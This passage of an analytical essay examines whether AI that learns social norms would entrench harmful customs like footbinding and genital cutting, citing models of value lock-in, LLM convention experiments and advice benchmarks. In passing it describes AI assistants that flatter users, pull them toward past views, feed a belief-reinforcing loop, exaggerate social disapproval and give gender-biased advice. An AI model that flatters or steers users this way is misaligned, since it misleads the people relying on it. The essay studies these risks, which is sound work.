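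Leibo and colleagues mention Rosa Parks as someone who broke a norm on purpose to weaken it. An AI that learned from sanctions would have taken her arrest in 1955 as evidence that she had acted inappropriately. Good arguments might not have changed that judgment because, according to the 2026 paper by Leibo and colleagues, the norms that people absorb without putting them into words change through repetition, and are no more likely to move toward sound arguments than unsound ones. If AI resembles people in this way, as the theory assumes, reformers would have to outnumber their opponents before they had much influence on it.

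Overlapping authorities can help the victims of a norm, since a regulator may object when the neighbors don't. But an AI would need a rule for choosing between authorities that conflict. Senegal, for example, banned genital cutting in 1999, when many villages still practiced it. Hadfield notes that a country's laws apply to newcomers as soon as they arrive, which suggests putting the state first. Her advice to watch what people punish could favor the local norm instead. China's rulers banned footbinding in 1665, but for the next two centuries an observer would probably have seen far more disapproval of natural feet than punishment of bound ones. Putting the state first also wouldn't have helped Parks, because the law required segregation on buses.

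Hadfield also wants ordinary people, chosen as jurors are, to help judge which AI behavior is acceptable, which could keep a company from deciding alone. In a footbinding village, however, most of the jurors would have bound their own daughters' feet. Leibo and colleagues hope that people will be able to leave communities whose norms they dislike. A five-year-old girl facing footbinding could not leave, and Leibo and colleagues concede that leaving may also be too hard for people with close ties.

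Some critics call the framework relativist. Leibo and colleagues answer that it is pragmatic, because people can study and improve how societies prevent destructive conflict, whatever their norms are. But footbinding meets the standard of preventing destructive conflict. Villages lived with the custom peacefully for centuries, and a campaign against it would have looked like the source of conflict. The framework also has a more demanding goal, "collective flourishing". Footbinding fails to meet that goal if girls count as part of the collective, but an AI could not learn from a village's sanctions that girls count.

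Hadfield gives the most direct reply. Asked about AI and social institutions, she agreed that the world contains terrible value systems and called this "the human problem". In her view, researchers who put their own preferred values into AI would be acting undemocratically. Her warning is fair, but researchers who build AI to follow whatever norms it finds are also choosing for other people, including the girls in the village, who had no say in that choice.

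### The alternatives on the same case

An AI with values of its own could refuse to help with footbinding. In the marriage game, if it lowered the payoff by 2 for every family that bound, regardless of how common each practice was, the tipping point would rise from 60 to 70 percent. If it lowered the payoff by 8, the tipping point would reach 100 percent and the custom would no longer be stable.

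The same power would work against any custom the AI's designers disliked. Taking away 10 would be enough to end even a custom that did families no harm. Mistakes would also spread further, because one company's mistaken values could affect every community that uses its model, while an AI that follows local norms reinforces each community's errors only in that community. Even a well-meant rule can do harm. An AI that refused to discuss any cutting of girls, for example, could not have helped the Seattle doctors who thought a symbolic nick would save girls from a far worse operation.

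In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, proposed that AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had become more like the people we wish we were. He called this coherent extrapolated volition and meant it to avoid imposing anyone's present opinions. It suits cases like Malicounda, where better information turned women against cutting. Leibo and colleagues object that it treats all moral disagreement as a kind of misunderstanding. Somebody would also have to decide what counts as thinking better, and would probably rely on their own culture's idea of it. Yudkowsky limits the risk of imposing one group's view by including only wishes that cohere. But where people would still disagree after reflection, the AI would have no instruction, and a harmful norm could persist.

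Contractualists judge a rule by whether people could agree to it on fair terms. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing what place they would have in it. In the version of footbinding where girls' handwork made it profitable, parents got 12 each if everyone bound and 10 if no one did. If a bound daughter loses 10 and an unbound one loses nothing, someone equally likely to be a parent or a daughter would expect 1 with footbinding and 5 without it. Someone who cared only about the worst position would compare −10 with 0. Both would reject the custom, although the parents would have voted to keep it.

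Unlike a norm-learner, this method counts people who have no power to sanction anyone. But the AI needs a source for the figure of 10. Almost any honest estimate would lead to the same answer for footbinding, but the WHO and the Public Policy Advisory Network would presumably give very different numbers for a ritual nick. An AI that used either number would be taking one group's side.

Combining these methods may be more practical than using any one alone. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that AI should follow learned rules in familiar situations, adjust them in new ones, and help to create new rules by agreement when that is worth the effort. Most local norms concern things like greetings, clothing and jokes, and an AI can follow them without deciding whether they are good. A fixed limit makes more sense for permanent injury to someone who cannot object, because the AI may never receive the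 signal that would correct it. Such a limit will sometimes override a community wrongly, though the risk of this is small for infibulation and more serious for the nick.

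## Does AI hold existing norms in place or help them change?

A personal AI assistant could slow change in a norm without taking a view on the norm. It learns what its user values and gives advice to match. When the user's circumstances change, the advice still suits the user as they were before. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models mathematically what might happen if everyone had such an assistant.

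### How far behind would people fall?

In the model, V stands for a person's values, M for the assistant's record of those values, and E for the values that would serve the person best under current conditions. The simulations give each of these 60 dimensions, but one is enough to show how the model works. At every step, three things happen:

- The person learns from experience and moves a share w of the way from V to E.
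- The assistant's influence moves the person a share α of the way from V to M.
- The assistant updates its record, moving M a share λ of the way to V.

The full model adds random exploration and the influence of friends, but friends don't change the average person's lag when everyone faces the same conditions.

Suppose conditions keep changing, so E moves a distance d at each step. After a while, V and M move as fast as E but trail behind it. The record moves by λ(V − M) per step, which must equal d, so M trails V by d/λ. Experience moves the person forward by w(E − V), while the assistant pulls them back by α(V − M), which equals αd/λ. The difference must also equal d, so the person trails E by d(α + λ)/(λw).

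By default, α and λ are 0.1 and w is 0.05, which gives a lag of 40 steps of drift. Without the assistant's influence, the lag is 1/w, or 20 steps.

| Assistant's influence, α | Assistant's learning speed, λ | Person's lag, in steps of drift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 20 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 22 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 |

An assistant that learns faster holds people back less, but the lag never falls below 20 steps, because the modeled assistant can only pull people toward their own past. So the conclusion that any influence makes the lag worse follows almost directly from the assumptions. A real assistant also tells people things they didn't know, which could raise w.

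Tomašev and colleagues cite good evidence that AI influences people. In one experiment, writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. In another, short conversations with AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But in these experiments AI moved people toward the position it argued for, so they don't show that AI pulls people back toward their own earlier views, which is what α measures.

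The model also contains what the paper calls a "trust trap". People use the assistant less when its record differs from their values, but not when it differs from E. With the default settings and a steady drift, the record stays so close to people's values that they use the assistant more than 99 percent of the time, however far both have fallen behind E. An assistant that flatters its user would make the gap between its record and their values even harder to notice.

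In another version, institutions respond to what people value, so E also moves toward the population's average at rate κ. If outside conditions alone would move E by u per step, its actual speed is u/(1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ)). With κ at 0.05 and the other values as before, society changes by u/3 per step, compared with u/2 without AI influence. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation", because people hold back their institutions as well as themselves.

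The paper proposes reducing the assistant's influence, α, when a person's values are far from E and restoring it once the person has caught up. The assistant should also learn faster during that time, because otherwise its record stays near the old values and pulls the person back when its influence returns. This works well in the equations, but it requires the assistant to know E. The paper acknowledges that a real system would have to rely on indirect signals. In a community with a harmful norm, the most obvious signal is what people reward and punish.

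### Delay without capture

If conditions stop changing, the assistant's record comes to match the person, and its pull disappears. The person ends up at E, as they would have without an assistant. Tomašev and colleagues also prove that the basic model always settles again after a shock.

The researchers describe people under strong AI influence as trapped after a sudden change, but the equations imply that those people are still adjusting, only slowly. In one simulation, the researchers followed the population for 120 steps after E jumped. For a single person with w and λ at their default values, 6 percent of the original gap would remain at the end if α were 0.1. If α were 0.5, 37 percent would remain and the gap would still be shrinking.

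The single-user model has only one resting point, which doesn't depend on what other people do, so it can show AI delaying a change but not keeping a society in a bad equilibrium. The marriage game has two stable patterns, and a village where everyone binds their daughters' feet will keep doing so indefinitely. In that game, the AI that favored the majority's practice did more lasting damage, because it left a family worse off if it stopped alone for as long as most families kept binding.

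The version with responsive institutions comes a little closer. If outside conditions stop changing, society can settle on any values, because the best values follow the ones people already have. But after a push it settles on new values, while a village in the marriage game goes back to footbinding if only a few families stop. The paper also sketches an extension in which people ignore anyone whose values differ too much from their own, which could produce several lasting groups with different norms.

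Values that a developer builds into an assistant have a permanent effect on the user. If the assistant's record moves toward the developer's fixed values as quickly as it moves toward the user's, then with the default settings the user's values settle halfway between E and the developer's. Tomašev and colleagues see this mainly as a threat to cultural diversity, but the same effect could move people away from a harmful norm if the developer's values were better than the community's.

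E is the right direction by assumption in the model, so the model can't be used to judge which values are better. The researchers acknowledge that some changes are for the worse, such as the erosion of human rights protections. In those cases, an assistant that held people to their earlier values would be useful.

### Conventions among language models

AI agents may also develop conventions among themselves. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of 24 copies of a language model play a naming game similar to the one Damon Centola's team used with people. In each turn, two randomly chosen copies each picked one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each copy saw only its own last five turns and was not told it was in a group. Groups still settled on a single letter,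 within about 15 rounds for three of the four models.

Some groups developed preferences that their members didn't have, so a developer who tested one member alone would not have predicted them. With only the letters Q and M to choose from, a copy of Llama 3.1 with no memory picked M 50.8 percent of the time, which is consistent with chance, but groups of these copies favored M. The bias came from how copies reacted when they failed to match a partner's letter. A copy that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, went back to M 85 percent of the time. A copy that had played Q first and then M, and failed both times, went back to Q only 45 percent of the time.

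The researchers then added committed copies that always played the other letter. The share needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2 to 67 percent, depending on the model and the letter. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned their weaker letter without any committed copies. Both letters earned the same reward, so the differences came from the models' biases, and the 25 percent threshold from Centola's experiment is a poor guide to groups of AI agents. But the experiment doesn't show whether such groups would keep a harmful norm, because no letter was worse than another and the agents couldn't punish each other.

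### Feedback between AI and its users

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI and its users can lead each other into false beliefs. Developers train AI on what people say, people learn from the AI, and developers train the next version on what those people say. A user who treats the AI's answer as independent evidence counts their own opinion twice, because the answer already includes it.

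In the paper's model, each person keeps making their own imperfect measurements of some quantity. The AI gives some weight to each person's belief, and each person gives some weight to the AI's. If the product of these two weights and the number of people is 1 or less, everyone eventually learns the truth. If it is more than 1, they become more and more confident of a false answer.

With 100 people, lock-in occurs if both weights exceed 0.1. Even this low threshold may be hard to reach, because Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. If the AI did the same and gave each of the 100 people a weight of 0.01, lock-in would occur only if users trusted the AI's belief more than their own.

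The researchers also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model. The copies repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had summarized their own opinions, and on all four topics their opinions moved toward one extreme. This is weak evidence about people, since the same model was used for every participant and for the authority.

The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analyzed about 740,000 conversations with ChatGPT models and measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages. Over a year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward after each of the three model updates they could study. Among the heaviest users, all six measures of variety showed a decline after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. The researchers call this early-stage evidence.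 Variety in messages may also fall because people bring fewer topics to a chatbot, even if they hold as many opinions as before.

The mathematical model concerns questions with a true answer, so it applies best to norms that rest on a factual mistake, such as a false belief about what the neighbors privately think.

### Advice to people under harmful norms

AI can also affect norms through the advice it gives. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi et al., 2026) contains 400 requests for help, based on human rights reports, from imagined people whose circumstances limit what they can do. The messages only imply the constraint. In one, a girl watches her twin brother leave for school each morning, and the reader has to infer that she is in Afghanistan, where girls over twelve can't go to school.

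An AI judge scored the answers of 15 models from 1 to 5. Every model scored higher for understanding the user's situation than for giving advice the user could act on. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 4.41 for understanding and 4.17 for advice. The researchers also scored how well each model avoided "social harm", meaning advice that could bring punishment from the user's family, employer or community. On this measure, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 2.68, and no model scored above 3.07.

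Models told a woman falsely accused of adultery and facing a council of tribal elders to seek mediation or have an open conversation. They suggested that a woman under pressure to marry her rapist call the police. In the terms of the marriage game, following this advice means deviating from an equilibrium by oneself. The advice doesn't endorse the norm, but following it exposes the user to punishment and does little to weaken the norm, because everyone else still has the same reasons to comply. The scores come mainly from one AI judge, although they closely matched those given by people from the regions on a sample of answers.

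Other advice reinforces norms. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, asked four leading models to advise men and women who were negotiating a job offer. The models recommended lower salary targets to women. They also put more weight on flexibility and caregiving when advising women, and on money and advancement when advising men. A lower target might be sensible for one woman if employers think badly of women who ask for more, but if every woman follows such advice, employers will go on expecting women to ask for less.

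Whether a model criticizes a norm can depend on whether the question names a country. The three models in *The Culture Within* (2026) described norms about gender roles as outdated stereotypes when no country was mentioned, but accepted the same norms when a country was named. The paper attributes this to the models treating the norm as a description of a place. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that models left the least room for personal preference when both people in a situation came from the same country. A woman who rejects a custom of her own country might therefore get less support from a model than a foreigner would.

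Some AI safety tests reward advice that works within local norms. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a test of child safety, includes scoring rules for Pakistan. The rules favor answers that tell a girl who reports abuse to confide in a mother, aunt or female teacher, because public disclosure could set off a reaction over family honor. They also penalize answers that coach a child to question Islam publicly, because of the risk of mob violence. These rules are sensible for the child who is asking, but a model could score well on them without helping to change the norms that make it dangerous for her to speak out.

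### Does AI exaggerate disapproval?

Someone thinking of breaking a norm might ask an AI how others would react. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) compared how 871 Americans and six language models expected observers to react to 450 everyday offenses, such as taking credit for a coworker's work. The models predicted more punishment than people did, and their predictions got worse as the observer became more distant from the offender. When the observer was a stranger, people most often answered that the stranger would do nothing.

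Such exaggeration could keep a norm going. In the earlier example of a village where most people privately oppose a norm, an opponent breaks it if he knows that only 20 people would disapprove, but he would comply if an AI convinced him the number was 35. Rai and colleagues call this danger "AI-mediated pluralistic ignorance".

The study identifies a possible risk, but it didn't test whether users believe the models' predictions. It also compared those predictions with what Americans expect, not with how people react. Since people often overestimate punishment, the models' error may be larger than the study found.

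### Could AI help people change together?

In Saudi Arabia and Somalia, researchers changed some people's behavior by telling them what their neighbors privately thought. AI might help campaigners find other places where people misjudge one another's views. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) tested four language models on survey data from 125 countries. On average, people underestimated by 29 percentage points the share of others who would give 1 percent of their income to fight climate change. The best model predicted people's guesses of that share to within about 5 points, roughly as well as ordinary statistical methods.

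For this, the model needed survey data on what people themselves were willing to give. Someone would still have to find out what people privately think, which is hard when they are afraid to say so. The predictions were also worse in poorer and less connected countries, which include many where female genital cutting is common. Powdthavee and Geiger suggest using such predictions to direct campaigns, but did not try this.

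YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, tested open dissent, though only among AI agents. In each of 100 scenarios, 16 of 20 agents were instructed to oppose a policy privately. Depending on the model, 64 to 94 percent of these agents did not oppose it in public. This was partly because their instructions said they wanted to fit in, but most still conformed when YS removed that instruction. One agent then objected openly and asked whether it was alone. For seven of the eight models, open opposition rose substantially in at most 26 percent of scenarios.

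YS concludes that simulations like this may make norms look more stable than they are among people. That may be so, but a single objection is weak evidence of what a group thinks, whereas the Saudi men learned the opinion of a whole room. If an opponent of a norm believes that 70 of his neighbors support it, one dissenter lowers his estimate to 69, and he still has good reason to comply.

AI could address the coordination problem more directly by matching people who are willing to change together, but this seems to be only an idea so far. A family could tell an assistant in confidence that it would stop binding its daughters' feet if enough other families did. The assistant would reveal the names only once enough families had agreed.

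In the marriage game, "enough" could mean about 40 percent of families, the share at which the rest would follow, but a family that wants to be as well off right away as it was before would wait for 80 percent. If the assistant also introduced the families' children to one another, so that half of all matches were between families of the same type, that family would need to wait for only 60 percent.

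A leak would expose every family that signed up, and people who enforce a norm could use the same tool to organize. Matching would also achieve little where few people privately want to stop, as seems true of mothers in Senegambia.

AI can also offer information that people can't safely ask their neighbors for. *Designing Around Stigma* (2026) explores how a language model could give young women discreet advice about menstrual health where shame keeps people from discussing it. It is a design study and doesn't show that such a tool weakens the stigma. The conspiracy theory experiment gives more reason to think that AI can correct a false belief, such as the fear that an uncut woman's baby will die at birth.

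But correcting beliefs one person at a time may not be enough. The women of Malicounda learned together, whereas a mother who gets the same facts from a chatbot may change her mind about cutting without knowing whether her neighbors have changed theirs.
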